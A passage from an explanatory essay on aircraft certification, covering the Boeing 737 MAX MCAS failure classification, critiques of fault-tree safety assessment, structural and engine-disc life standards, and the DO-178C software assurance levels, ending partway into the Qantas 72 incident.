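Boeing had classed an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as major, two classes below catastrophic. Under the rules set out earlier, a single failure may cause a major condition if it is rare enough. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee, which investigated the Lion Air crash, reported in 2019 that the classification also meant Boeing did not have to produce the detailed failure analysis and fault tree required for more severe conditions. A fault tree would have immediately shown that MCAS relied on a single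 sensor.

The classification depended on how pilots would respond. The NTSB found in a 2019 report that Boeing expected them to notice the stabiliser moving, pull back on the control column and use the trim switches to return it to its position. If the movement continued, they were to follow a memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser. Boeing had tested this in a simulator by moving the stabiliser, without simulating the false sensor reading that would cause the movement in service. Its test pilots therefore did not face the false stall warning and the conflicting speed and altitude readings that the Lion Air crew faced.

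The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported in September 2020 that FAA guidance assumed a pilot would respond within four seconds. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and had judged the result catastrophic. The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA.

The difference in reaction time matters because MCAS, in its final form, moved the stabiliser by about 0.27 degrees per second, up to a limit of 2.5 degrees. A pilot would have had about 1.1 degrees to correct after four seconds and the full 2.5 degrees after ten. MCAS could also activate again five seconds after the pilot released the trim switches, for as long as the false reading lasted.

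### A design that outgrew its assessment

Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed. The software activated only if the angle of attack and the g-force were both high, and it could move the stabiliser by no more than 0.6 degrees. In 2016, after flight tests, Boeing extended the function to low speeds, where the controls must move further to have the same effect. It raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and removed the g-force condition. In fault-tree terms, Boeing had removed an AND gate, so a false angle-of-attack reading alone could now activate MCAS in level flight.

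The US Transportation Department's inspector general found in 2020 that some of the FAA's flight-test staff knew about this change but key certification engineers did not. The FAA had already appointed an international panel of regulators, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, to review the certification. In its report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the panel asked whether poor communication helped a "relatively benign" function become much more aggressive without a proper look at the consequences. According to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019), the panel also found that the FAA's limited involvement and inadequate awareness of MCAS kept it from properly assessing the certification work that Boeing proposed. Reuters quotes the panel's finding that MCAS "was not evaluated as a complete and integrated function" in the documents the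 FAA received.

The rules for modified aircraft were part of the problem. The MAX was an amendment to a design that the FAA first certified in 1967. For an amendment, the manufacturer must assess the parts it changes and the areas those changes affect, but it need not analyse every interaction across the aircraft. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing and the FAA had followed this procedure, but that the procedure did not adequately address cumulative changes, systems integration or human factors. Its chairman, Christopher Hart, wrote that as systems become more complex, compliance with every applicable regulation "does not necessarily ensure safety".

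### The FAA's estimate after the first crash

In November 2018, nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions on the runaway-stabiliser procedure to the flight manual. In December, its analysts estimated that as many as 15 more fatal crashes would follow over the life of the fleet if Boeing left MCAS as it was. The House committee made the estimate public a year later.

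A catastrophic condition that just met the target of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour would occur, on average, 15 times in 15 billion flight hours. A hypothetical fleet of 5,000 aircraft, each flying 100,000 hours, would fly 500 million hours in total. Fifteen crashes in that time would be a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, thirty times the target.

The FAA relied on the revised instructions and let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House committee, said the estimate assumed 99 out of 100 crews would respond correctly within ten seconds. The Ethiopian Airlines crash came about three months later. The estimate correctly identified an unacceptable risk, but both it and the decision to keep flying depended on the kind of assumption about pilots that had already proved wrong once.

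Before the MAX returned to service, Boeing changed MCAS to compare both angle-of-attack sensors and stay off if they disagree. It now activates only once for each rise in the angle of attack, and pilots can always overcome it with the control column. Like the battery redesign, these changes limited the harm that one failure could do.

### Leveson's case against component reliability

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that this style of assessment is misdirected because safety is a property of the complete system. A component is reliable if it does what its specification requires, but whether that is safe depends on the rest of the system and on how people use it. For example, a valve that opens every time on command is reliable, but it is dangerous if the command comes at the wrong moment.

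An accident can happen even when every component meets its specification. Leveson's best-known example is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft lost in 1999. Its legs probably produced a brief signal as they unfolded during the descent, which was normal. The software treated the signal as touchdown, as its requirements allowed, and shut off the engines well above the surface. Making the legs or the computer more reliable would not have helped.

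Leveson concludes that fault trees built from component failures will miss many accidents in systems that depend on software. Her alternative, system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), starts from the commands that people and computers give. Analysts ask when each command would be unsafe, including when it comes too late or stops too soon, and what could lead a person or computer to give it unsafely. In STPA, the system includes pilots, managers and regulators. In 2014 she and several colleagues applied STPA to the wheel-brake example in ARP 4761, the guide to aircraft safety assessment, and reported hazards missing from the guide's own analysis.

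Defenders of probabilistic assessment accept part of this criticism. George Apostolakis, a nuclear engineer, replied to similar objections in *How Useful Is Quantitative Risk Assessment?* (2004). He conceded that the models handle human error, software and organisational problems poorly, and he did not want anyone to base a decision on the numbers alone. But he argued that the models are valuable because analysts must work through thousands of possible accident sequences, including combinations of failures that designers had overlooked, and can then see which matter most. Defenders can also point to the safety record of airliners, in which Hart says certification played a major role.

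The battery case mostly supports the defenders. It began with an ordinary component failure, and an ordinary failure analysis should have caught what followed. Ladkin calls Boeing's analysis "obviously inadequate" and faults how Boeing traced the effects of a short circuit. Under the draft FAA guidance that Boeing said it was using, applicants were already supposed to justify their assumptions or allow for them being wrong. Leveson's argument still applies in part, because GS Yuasa's batteries had passed Boeing's acceptance checks, and the grounding that helped the heat spread came from how the battery was installed in the aircraft.

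MCAS is closer to Leveson's description, because the software did what Boeing had specified and the specification was unsafe. But each accident began with a false sensor reading, so these were not accidents in which every component worked. On the Lion Air aircraft, mechanics had installed a replacement sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. A defender can fairly say that the single-failure rule would have excluded the design if Boeing had classed the malfunction as catastrophic. Leveson still has the better argument on this point, because Boeing's classification depended on predicting how pilots would behave amid several alarms, and no sensor failure rate could supply that prediction.

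STPA cannot replace the calculation, because it produces no probability. It cannot show whether two hydraulic pumps are enough or how often mechanics should test a backup. An analyst using it at Boeing would also have needed a realistic estimate of how long pilots take to respond, and might have accepted the same four seconds. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommends keeping the existing safety assessments but having regulators evaluate every change from the perspective of the whole aircraft, which it defines to include the flight and maintenance crews. It also recommends removing or reducing hazards through design, with as little reliance on pilots as possible.

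### The 2020 act and the 2024 guidance

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path or airspeed without a command from the crew, including how the system can fail. The act also limits what the FAA may delegate to the manufacturer's own staff, who had approved much of the work on both the 787 and the MAX. Before delegating work on critical design features, the FAA must review and validate the assumptions about human behaviour. The act also requires the FAA to work with other regulators on the rules for modified aircraft.

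The FAA's 2024 circular implements section 115 of the act, which requires applicants to clearly document certain technical details and failure modes, and the time pilots need to respond to them. An FAA engineer should therefore be able to find an assumption like the four-second response in the applicant's documents and question it. The circular also has a chapter on modifications to already certified aircraft. The requirement to justify assumptions and data, described earlier, addresses the NTSB's main criticism of the battery assessment.

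The circular also explains how § 25.1309 applies to a system like MCAS. The section does not cover an aircraft's natural handling, which is covered by other rules, but it does apply to any system a manufacturer relies on to meet those rules. The section would still permit a design that depends on one sensor if the manufacturer classed the malfunction as major and the FAA agreed.

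## Parts held to fixed strength and life standards

Regulators hold a wing or a turbine disc to a deterministic standard. The rule sets a load, a crack size or a number of flights, and the part either meets it or does not. The manufacturer does not have to calculate a failure rate.

### Limit load, ultimate load and the static test

Part 25 defines the limit load as the greatest load expected in service, for example in a severe gust. The ultimate load is the limit load multiplied by a factor of safety, which is 1.5 unless another rule sets a different figure. The structure must carry the limit load without harmful permanent deformation, and the ultimate load for three seconds without breaking. A manufacturer may rely on calculation alone only if experience has shown the method to be reliable for that kind of structure.

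Engineers usually test the strength of a new airliner's wings by bending them upwards on a complete airframe with hydraulic jacks. A Boeing 777 wing passed in 1995, breaking at 1.54 times limit load. An Airbus A380 wing broke at about 1.45 times limit load in 2006, and Airbus had to strengthen it. The FAA lists factors of safety among fail-safe design techniques and says they allow for "undefined or unforeseeable adverse conditions".

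If the limit load on a fitting between wing and fuselage is 100 kilonewtons (kN), and one fitting holds 150 kN for three seconds in a test, engineers know that this fitting, when new, was at least 50 per cent stronger than it should ever need to be. They do not know how strong the next one will be, how often the load in service will exceed 100 kN, or how much strength will remain after twenty years of corrosion and small cracks. On statistics alone, one pass in one trial shows, at 95 per cent confidence, only that at least 5 per cent of such fittings would pass. Engineers find the test convincing because they have other reasons to think the fittings are alike, including a controlled manufacturing process and stress calculations that the test can confirm.

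This result would be hard to turn into a failure rate. If the fittings' strengths are normally distributed around 150 kN with a standard deviation of 7.5 kN, about one in 80 billion would break at limit load. But if one fitting in a million has a hidden flaw that halves its strength, about one in a million would break, which is more than 70,000 times as many. Telling these two cases apart would take more full-scale tests than anyone could afford.

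### Safe life, fail-safe design and damage tolerance

Metal can also fatigue, meaning it cracks under repeated loads that are far too small to break it at once. Section 25.571 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Damage—tolerance and fatigue evaluation of structure*, requires manufacturers to show that fatigue, corrosion, manufacturing defects and accidental damage will not cause a catastrophic failure during the aircraft's operational life.

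The simplest approach is safe life, which does not depend on anyone finding a crack. Engineers test specimens until they crack, set a flight limit well short of that point, and require airlines to scrap the part when it reaches the limit, whatever its condition.

In fail-safe structure, several members share the load, so the others can hold if one breaks. This helps only if someone finds the broken member before the others fail too. In 1977 a Boeing 707 freighter lost its right tailplane while approaching Lusaka in Zambia, and all six people on board died. Fatigue had broken the upper part of the rear spar, and the remaining structure failed before inspectors found the damage. British investigators blamed the fatigue and inadequate fail-safe design, and criticised the inspections.

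Damage tolerance, which the FAA added to its rules in 1978, combines strength with inspection. Engineers assume that the structure will crack and show that it can still carry reasonable loads until someone finds the crack. Under the FAA's *Damage Tolerance and Fatigue Evaluation of Structure* (2011), they identify where damage is likely, what size of crack inspectors can detect, and how large a crack can grow before the structure can no longer carry limit load. The 1.5 factor does not apply to the cracked structure, so a crack of that maximum size leaves no margin above limit load.

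The time a crack takes to grow between these two sizes determines the inspection interval. Suppose inspectors can find a crack 5 mm long, and it takes another 12,000 flights to reach the dangerous length. Inspecting every 12,000 flights would give them only one chance to find it, while inspecting every 4,000 flights would give them three. If each inspection finds nine out of ten such cracks, and the misses are independent, all three inspections will miss one crack in 1,000. The true figure may be worse, because a bracket that hides the crack from one inspector will hide it from the next.

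A rule in the Federal Register (1998) describes damage tolerance as the preferred method. Manufacturers may use safe life instead where damage tolerance is impractical, and the FAA gives landing gear as an example. The steel in landing gear carries such high stresses that a crack can become dangerous while it is still too small to find reliably.

Inspections are also less reliable when many small cracks form close together, a condition engineers call widespread fatigue damage. In 1988 such cracks linked up along a joint in an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737, and part of the cabin roof tore off in flight. The FAA therefore does not let manufacturers rely on inspections alone where such cracking could occur. They must also set a limit on the aircraft's total flights or hours and support it with evidence from full-scale fatigue tests.

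### Life limits for engine parts

A jet engine's discs hold its blades and spin thousands of times a minute. If a disc bursts, the engine casing usually cannot stop the pieces. Section 33.70 therefore requires manufacturers to set life limits for such parts.

The FAA's *Damage Tolerance for High Energy Turbine Engine Rotors* (2001), advisory circular AC 33.14-1, describes the traditional method of setting a rotor disc's approved life. Engineers define a typical flight from engine start to shutdown and calculate the disc's temperatures and stresses throughout. They use fatigue tests on specimens to estimate the number of flights after which one disc in 1,000 would have a crack about 0.8 mm long and 0.4 mm deep. The approved life is a fraction of that number.

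Nearly all the discs that airlines scrap under this system are still sound. But the calculation assumes normal metal and manufacturing, so a disc with a serious internal flaw could fail well before its limit.

### What the probability requirement leaves out

The FAA's circular on system safety, AC 25.1309-1B, lists several exemptions from the probability requirement and gives reasons for only some of them.

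| Exempt from the requirement | Standard that applies instead | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Airframe structure | Strength, fatigue and design rules elsewhere in part 25 | None |
| Certain jams of control surfaces or pilots' controls | The aircraft must still be able to fly and land safely | None |
| Single brake failures that lengthen the stopping distance | The failure may at most double the braked stopping distance | This limit is safe enough, and circumstances vary too much to determine the outcome or frequency |
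| Certain failures of escape slides and emergency lighting | Required design features or specific reliability demonstrations | Too many factors can lead to an evacuation for anyone to determine its probability |
| Uncontained rotor failure, and rupture or burn-through of an engine case | Engine standards in part 33 and rules on installation | Other rules address these failures |
| Release of propeller debris | Propeller standards in part 35 and a rule on installation | Another rule addresses it |

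The exemption for structure does not cover every load-bearing part. A rod in a flight-control linkage, for example, is part of a system, so the probability requirement and the single-failure rule apply to it. The FAA explains that such a rod could break for reasons the fatigue and damage-tolerance rules do not cover. It makes exceptions for the main structure of the landing gear, the horizontal stabiliser surface and other control surfaces.

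### Why engineers do not start from a failure rate

The engineering reasons for treating structure differently are easier to find than the FAA's stated reasons. A system can meet a very low failure-rate target with independent channels, but an engine has no second fan disc to take over if the first fails, so any claim to meet such a target would depend entirely on the failure rate of one part.

Service experience supplies little data for estimating that rate. Airlines retire discs before they are likely to crack and repair structure when they find damage, so a successful programme leaves few failures to count. Tests cannot supply the missing data, since a manufacturer may break only one complete airframe. The few failures in service also tend to involve an unusual load or flaw, and testing a normal part provides little information about either.

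Engineers could still calculate the probability that a single part will fail if they knew how often flaws of each size occur, how fast cracks grow from them and how often inspectors miss them. The industry collected this information for titanium engine discs after a serious accident.

### Sioux City and the titanium calculation

In July 1989 the fan disc in the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 burst in flight. Fragments disabled all three hydraulic systems, and the crash landing at Sioux City, Iowa, killed 112 of the 296 people on board. The disc had made 15,503 of the 18,000 flights its life limit allowed. Investigators traced the fracture to a fatigue crack that had started at a "hard alpha" flaw, a brittle region that forms when titanium absorbs too much nitrogen or oxygen during melting. Inspectors had examined the disc several times without finding the crack.

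The FAA asked engine manufacturers whether their designs could account for such flaws. AC 33.14-1, published in 2001, sets out the resulting method, a probabilistic calculation that supplements the life limit and cannot be used to extend it. The circular applied only to new titanium rotor designs. In 2007, the FAA introduced § 33.70, which made damage-tolerance assessment a requirement. *Damage Tolerance for Material Anomalies in Titanium Life-Limited Turbine Engine Rotors* (2023) updated the titanium method.

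The target is at most 10⁻⁹ bursts per flight for each component and 5 × 10⁻⁹ for all the critical titanium rotating parts in an engine combined. The calculation has five steps.

1. Divide the disc into zones in which a crack of a given size would grow at about the same rate. The FAA's worked example, a simple titanium ring, has 36 zones.
2. Estimate how many flaws of each size each zone contains, from its volume and the recorded frequency of flaws.
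3. Treat every flaw as a sharp crack from the first flight, turned in the worst direction, and calculate how many flights it needs to break the disc.
4. Find the probability that a zone contains a flaw that would break the disc within its service life, allowing for the chance that an inspection finds it first.
5. Combine the zones and divide by the number of flights in the disc's life.

For the worked example, the FAA gives the number of flaws that remain in a million pounds (about 450 tonnes) of titanium after inspection during manufacture. There are about 59 flaws with an area of at least 0.0025 mm², 0.5 of at least 0.6 mm², and 0.016 of at least 6.4 mm². The industry derived such figures by modelling production from raw ingot to finished part and comparing the results with service experience.

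The example also uses a formula for crack growth, in metres per flight:

da/dN = 9.25 × 10⁻¹³ × (ΔK)^3.87

Here a is the size of the crack, N is the number of flights, and ΔK is the change in stress intensity at the crack's tip during each flight. ΔK rises with the stress and with the square root of the crack's size. Because the exponent is large, 10 per cent more stress makes a crack grow about 45 per cent faster.

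These data allow a rough estimate of the probability that a flaw will break the ring. The ring weighs about 280 pounds and has a life of 20,000 flights. A flaw about 1 mm across in its most highly stressed metal would take roughly that long to break it. A million pounds of titanium contains about 0.3 flaws of this size or larger, so the probability that one ring contains such a flaw is 280 × 0.3 ÷ 1,000,000, or about 1 in 12,000. Dividing by 20,000 flights gives a failure probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁹ per flight. The FAA's full calculation gives a lower figure, 1.9 × 10⁻⁹, because much of the ring is under less stress and flaws there grow more slowly.

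The ring therefore misses the component target. In the FAA's example, inspecting the disc with ultrasound when mechanics first remove it as a separate part reduces the figure to 1.3 × 10⁻⁹. Halving the echo strength at which discs are rejected reduces it to 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is 1 per cent below the target.

That margin is much smaller than the uncertainty in the method. When several manufacturers calculated the risk for the same ring, assuming no inspection, about 90 per cent of the results fell between 1.27 × 10⁻⁹ and 1.93 × 10⁻⁹. The FAA therefore calls the result a relative risk, which can be used to compare designs with the same inputs but not to predict how many discs will burst.

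The component target also differs in meaning from the 10⁻⁹ target for catastrophic failure conditions. It is a rate per flight rather than per hour and counts every burst, whether or not anyone is hurt. The FAA chose a target that manufacturers could meet and that would reduce bursts to between a third and a tenth of the rate for 1990s designs. For an aircraft with two engines exactly at the engine target, the total burst rate would be 10⁻⁸ per flight.

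### Where the data run out

According to the FAA, no titanium rotor part has cracked or broken because of hard alpha since 1990. The calculation can account for only part of this record, because the FAA published it eleven years into that period and only for new designs. The FAA also credits cleaner metal and better inspections. It deliberately kept the 1996 frequency of flaws in its data, partly as a margin for other kinds of flaw in titanium.

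In 1996 the titanium fan hub of a Delta Air Lines MD-88 broke during take-off at Pensacola, Florida, and killed two passengers. The hub had cracked from a hole that the manufacturer damaged while drilling it. The 2001 circular contained no standard data on machining flaws, and the FAA issued guidance on holes in 2009, in *Damage Tolerance of Hole Features in High-Energy Turbine Engine Rotors*. Standard flaw data were also missing for nickel alloys, which manufacturers use in the hotter parts of engines. In 2016 a nickel-alloy turbine disc burst on an American Airlines Boeing 767 at Chicago, and the NTSB traced the fracture to a flaw inside the metal. In 2023 the FAA and the industry were still developing standard flaw data for nickel.

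A probability for a single part can therefore be useful where engineers have measured the flaws that matter, but it covers only those flaws. Similarly, the FAA normally expects a deterministic assessment of airframes but may accept a probabilistic one where several members share the load. The manufacturer must then use test or operational data to show that loss of the aircraft is extremely improbable.

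### The statistics inside a fixed margin

Fixed standards also depend on statistics. To calculate whether a spar is strong enough, engineers need a design value for the strength of its metal, called an allowable. Under § 25.613, at least 99 per cent of the material must be stronger than the allowable, with 95 per cent confidence, if the failure of one member would mean the loss of the whole component. If other members could take over the load, 90 per cent is enough.

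Engineers can meet these requirements by testing small pieces of material. If they break 299 randomly chosen pieces, they can use the strength of the weakest as the 99 per cent value without assuming how strengths are distributed, because the chance that all 299 are stronger than the true value is 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 0.05. The 90 per cent value needs only 29 pieces. Breaking 299 strips of aluminium is practical in a laboratory, but breaking that many wings would be too expensive for any manufacturer.

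Loads involve similar estimates. The FAA wants fatigue assessments to use measured records of gusts, manoeuvres and landings where these exist. The life limit of an engine disc starts from the life of the weakest one in 1,000 discs. An inspection interval depends on how likely inspectors are to find a crack of a given size.

The 1.5 factor has no comparable derivation. It dates from the 1930s, and the main argument for it is the service record of aircraft that met it. That record also reflects conservative loads, careful manufacturing and regular inspection, so engineers cannot tell from it how much the factor contributes by itself. They can state a wing's required margin over the limit load and their confidence in the strength of its metal, but not how often such a wing would break.

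## Why software is given a development standard instead of a failure rate

Copies of a program are identical and do not wear out, unlike wings, which differ slightly in strength even when built to the same drawings. Regulators still treat flight software much as they treat a wing. They accept evidence that developers followed a standard, DO-178C, instead of asking the manufacturer for a failure rate. The standard is stricter for software whose malfunction could do more harm.

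### How a fixed program can fail at a rate

A program given the same inputs and stored data does the same thing every time, so a design error takes effect whenever the circumstances that trigger it occur. In his conference slides *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, the computer scientist John Rushby points out that the error itself is not probabilistic. But weather, routes, crew actions and hardware failures vary from flight to flight, so the triggering circumstances occur with some frequency.

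A software failure rate depends on how people use the program as well as on its code. For example, a program might miscalculate only when the crew moves the flaps while ice is blocking one airspeed sensor, a combination that occurs once in two million flight hours. A fleet that flies six million hours a year would have about three failures a year. If airlines moved the aircraft to colder routes and this combination became four times as common, the fleet would have about twelve failures a year with the same code.

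### Why the standard assigns no rate

Software can have a failure rate, but engineers cannot measure a very low one before the aircraft enters service. A new program has no operating history, and testing it long enough to demonstrate a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour is impractical. The FAA wrote in its 1988 circular on system safety that it was "not feasible to assess the number or kinds of software errors" that remain after development and testing (quoted in *In-flight upset*, a 2011 accident report by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau). It referred applicants to DO-178A, the edition of the software standard then in force.

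RTCA, an American standards body, published the first edition of DO-178 in 1982 and the current one, DO-178C, around the start of 2012. Under the 1992 edition, DO-178B, developing software to a given level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate" (quoted in Habli, Hawkins and Kelly, 2010, *Software safety*), so safety assessors cannot use the levels as they use hardware failure rates. DO-178C keeps that position.

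Engineers must still enter a value for software in the fault tree. In *Difference between software reliability and astrology*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Mike Ellims (2024) recalls asking FAA specialists in engine controls what failure rate to use, because the published guidance was unclear. They told him to use zero. The fault tree then shows whether the hardware meets the target, and the FAA relies on the development standard to keep software failures acceptably rare. Derek Jones, another engineer on the list, objected that if the rate is zero by definition, nobody can ever report software as the cause of a failure. Ellims replied that the zero applies only to the calculation and that the FAA knows software is imperfect. He often enters 10⁻⁶ for software to see where an error would matter most, then sets it back to zero for the official result.

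This is one engineer's recollection, but it fits the published position. A fault-tree total of 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ therefore covers only the hardware and assumes that the software does what it should.

### How severity sets the level

The safety assessment gives each piece of software a development assurance level based on the worst failure condition it could contribute to. Each level has a list of objectives, which are results the developer must demonstrate, such as traceability from every requirement to the code that implements it. The standard mostly leaves the method to the developer. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) gives the number of objectives for Levels A to D, shown here with two other differences between the levels.

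| Level | Worst failure condition | Objectives | Of these, with independence | Structural coverage required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 | Every condition within each decision |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 | Every decision |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | None |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | 0 | None |

"With independence" means that the person who checks an item, such as a requirement or a piece of code, is not the person who wrote it. Structural coverage measures how much of the code the tests exercised.

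At Level D, developers must show that the finished program meets its high-level requirements and handles abnormal inputs, but not that their tests reached every line. At Level A, they must also review the detailed design and source code, test the program against detailed requirements, and measure how much of the code the tests cover, often with a second person doing the checking.

The largest step is from Level D to Level C, which adds 36 objectives. The step from Level B to Level A adds only two, although the probability target for the failure condition becomes a hundred times stricter. One is the most demanding form of structural coverage. The other is a check on any machine code that developers cannot trace to the source code, for example because the compiler added it. Level A also requires independence for twelve more objectives than Level B does.

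A mistake about severity leads to a mistake in the software level. Boeing classified an unwanted activation of MCAS as major, and that classification alone would have called for Level C.

### A worked example of structural coverage

Consider software that deploys a thrust reverser if the pilot has pulled the lever and the aircraft is on the ground. It takes the aircraft to be on the ground if the wheels are carrying weight or spinning:

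deploy = (weight OR spin) AND lever

Each of the three inputs is a condition, and the whole expression is a decision. Statement coverage requires the tests to run every line, and one test in which the reverser deploys may be enough. Decision coverage requires the decision to come out both true and false. Two tests can do this, one with all three conditions true and one with all three false.

Level A requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which includes showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself while the others stay the same. For a decision with three conditions, four tests can be enough.

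| Test | Weight on wheels | Wheels spinning | Lever pulled | Deploy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | No | No | Yes | No |
| 3 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | No | No | No |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the weight on the wheels, tests 2 and 3 only in whether the wheels are spinning, and tests 1 and 4 only in the lever. Testing every combination would take eight tests. The difference grows quickly with the number of conditions. A decision with ten conditions has 1,024 combinations but may need only eleven tests for MC/DC.

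Suppose the programmer typed OR instead of AND, so that the code reads "weight OR spin OR lever". The code still passes the two tests for decision coverage, so the mistake goes undetected. It fails test 2, because it deploys the reverser when the pilot pulls the lever in flight.

In the 2011 paper that accompanies his slides, Rushby describes two further purposes of MC/DC. Developers must derive the tests from the requirements but measure coverage on the code. Code that no test reaches may therefore do something that nobody asked for. Developers also have to write detailed requirements, because the tests can reach every branch only if the requirements are about as detailed as the code.

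Even full test coverage cannot reveal that the requirement itself is wrong. On a flooded runway, the wheels may carry little weight and barely turn for some seconds. Software that passes all four tests then keeps the reverser locked just when the pilot needs it.

### Confidence that the software has no dangerous faults

Nearly all the objectives in DO-178C concern correctness, and higher levels have more of them. Rushby calls it a conundrum that more evidence of correctness should justify claiming that failures are rarer. His answer builds on work from the 1990s and 2000s by Bev Littlewood, Lorenzo Strigini and Antonia Bertolino.

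They start from a property that Rushby calls perfection. Perfect software never causes a safety failure, however long people use it, and it meets the requirements that its developers should have written. The thrust-reverser program is not perfect, but it is correct, meaning that it meets its written requirements.

Few engineers would declare a program perfect, but they may accept that it could be, and that each further check makes this more likely. The probability of perfection expresses how confident they are that the program is perfect. One way to picture it is as the share of programs that would never fail dangerously, out of all those that similar teams might have written for the same task with the same checks.

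A perfect program contributes nothing to the probability of failure, which leaves only the imperfect case:

P(failure) ≤ P(imperfect) × P(failure if imperfect)

Suppose one program in 100 from a given process contains a dangerous fault, and that a faulty one fails on one flight in 100,000. The probability of failure on a flight is then at most 0.01 × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁷. No fleet would see this rate, because in 99 cases out of 100 the software would never fail, and in the remaining case it would fail a hundred times as often. The figure describes how strongly an engineer should expect a failure before the aircraft enters service, whereas an airline can measure a pump's failure rate by counting failures.

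Multiplying the two estimates is valid only if the engineer's beliefs about them are independent. For example, an engineer who thinks a careless team would leave both more faults and worse ones cannot simply multiply the averages.

Industries differ in how much they rely on each of the two factors. According to Rushby, nuclear regulators assume that the software of a protection system is imperfect, which sets the first factor to 1, and rely on random testing to show that it fails less than once in 1,000 demands. If they accepted that the development process had reduced the probability of imperfection to 0.1, testing to show less than one failure in 100 demands would give the same result at much lower cost. Aircraft certification instead relies entirely on the first factor. It gives no credit for the second, in effect assuming that imperfect software will fail.

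Confidence in perfection suits a requirement that a catastrophe should not occur in the whole life of a fleet. Rushby and colleagues write the probability of n flights without failure as

P(no failure in n flights) = p + (1 − p)(1 − q)ⁿ

where p is the probability that the software is free of dangerous faults and q is the probability that a faulty version fails on any one flight. With the same numbers as before, p is 0.99 and q is 10⁻⁵. Over 100 million flights the second term all but vanishes, and the probability of no failure is 99 per cent. Compare a program that certainly has a fault but fails on only one flight in ten million. The average failure rate is again 10⁻⁷, yet the chance of 100 million flights without a failure is about 1 in 22,000.

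Regulators also want some protection in case the software is faulty. An aircraft may make only about a thousand test flights before approval, while the Airbus A320 family had made more than 62 million flights by the time of the 2014 paper. Rushby and colleagues argue that certification at first has to cover only a few aircraft for perhaps six months. If nothing goes wrong, that record supports the next six months with a larger fleet. If p, the probability that the software has no faults, is 0.9, and the fleet has flown without a failure, it has at least a 97 per cent chance of making the same number of flights again without one. This holds whatever the value of q, the probability that faulty software fails on a given flight.

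They call this the first scientific explanation of how software certification works in practice, but they present it as a hypothesis. To test it, they propose asking certifiers questions such as how many of 100 programs that met a given group of objectives would ever fail because of a particular kind of flaw.

### Does a stricter process lead to fewer failures?

Habli and colleagues see a "large inductive gap" between a good development process and a low failure rate. Good tools and methods do not necessarily produce good software, and a developer can meet every objective without producing evidence about the function that matters for safety. In a 2001 review they cite, John McDermid found no evidence that the processes for higher levels produce software with lower failure rates, though he did not claim to have settled the matter. Habli and colleagues want developers to use tests and analyses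 of the software itself to argue explicitly that it meets each safety requirement.

Defenders of development standards usually cite the service record. Rushby wrote around 2012 that nobody had attributed a crash in passenger service to a software error, and he considers two explanations for this.

- If the record supports a failure rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour, and imperfect software is bound to fail, then DO-178B must deliver a probability of imperfection of about 10⁻⁹.
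- Several incidents suggest a true rate nearer 10⁻⁷. Manufacturers also test whole aircraft extensively without claiming credit for it in the software assessment. If that testing shows that imperfect software fails less than once in 1,000 hours, DO-178B need only deliver a probability of imperfection of about 10⁻⁴, because 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷.

In the slides he says he does not know which is true, but in the revised paper he is sceptical of the first. He also credits the record partly to things outside the standard, such as experienced companies, a cautious industry that changes its designs slowly, and thorough accident investigation.

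The record has become worse since then. MCAS passed the test of correctness because it did what Boeing had specified, but it failed the test of perfection on both of the 737 MAX aircraft that crashed. This fits a pattern that Rushby had already noticed in incident reports, where essentially all flight software failures came from bad requirements and none from programming errors. DO-178 seems good at getting developers to build what the requirements describe, but much less able to ensure that the requirements are right.

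The service record is good evidence that the standard achieves something, but it does not resolve McDermid's doubt about the difference between levels. Researchers would need failure counts for Level A and Level C programs in comparable use to resolve it, and manufacturers do not publish them.

### Malaysia Airlines 124

On 1 August 2005, a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 was climbing through 38,000 feet after leaving Perth when its displays showed simultaneous warnings that it was flying too slowly and too fast. The nose pitched up, the aircraft climbed to about 41,000 feet, and the indicated airspeed fell from 270 to 158 knots. The captain disconnected the autopilot and returned to Perth.

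The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset event, 240 km north-west of Perth, WA* (2007) traces the event to the unit that measures the aircraft's speed and motion. The unit has six accelerometers, and its software is supposed to ignore any that fail. One failed in June 2001 and kept sending falsely high values, which the software ignored. The unit could work without it, so the airline did not have to replace it. But the software did not check the stored record of the failure when the unit restarted. When a second accelerometer failed four years later, the software excluded that one and began using the first again.

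The error had been in every version of the software. In an early version, other functions happened to suppress its effect, but the manufacturer revised those functions in a version released in December 1998. Even then, the circumstances that triggered the error were rare. The manufacturer knew of four other units in which two accelerometers had failed, and none had sent out false values, because accelerometers usually fail by giving no output rather than a high one.

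The developers had followed DO-178A and anticipated some of the changes in DO-178B. They tested every feature of the navigation software, but no test reproduced the whole sequence of a high-output failure, a restart and a second failure. MC/DC might not have required such a test, because it concerns the conditions in one decision, not the order of events over several years.

### Qantas 72

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth suddenly pitched down while cruising at 37,000 feet. The movement threw passengers and crew who were not wearing seat belts against the ceiling. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously.

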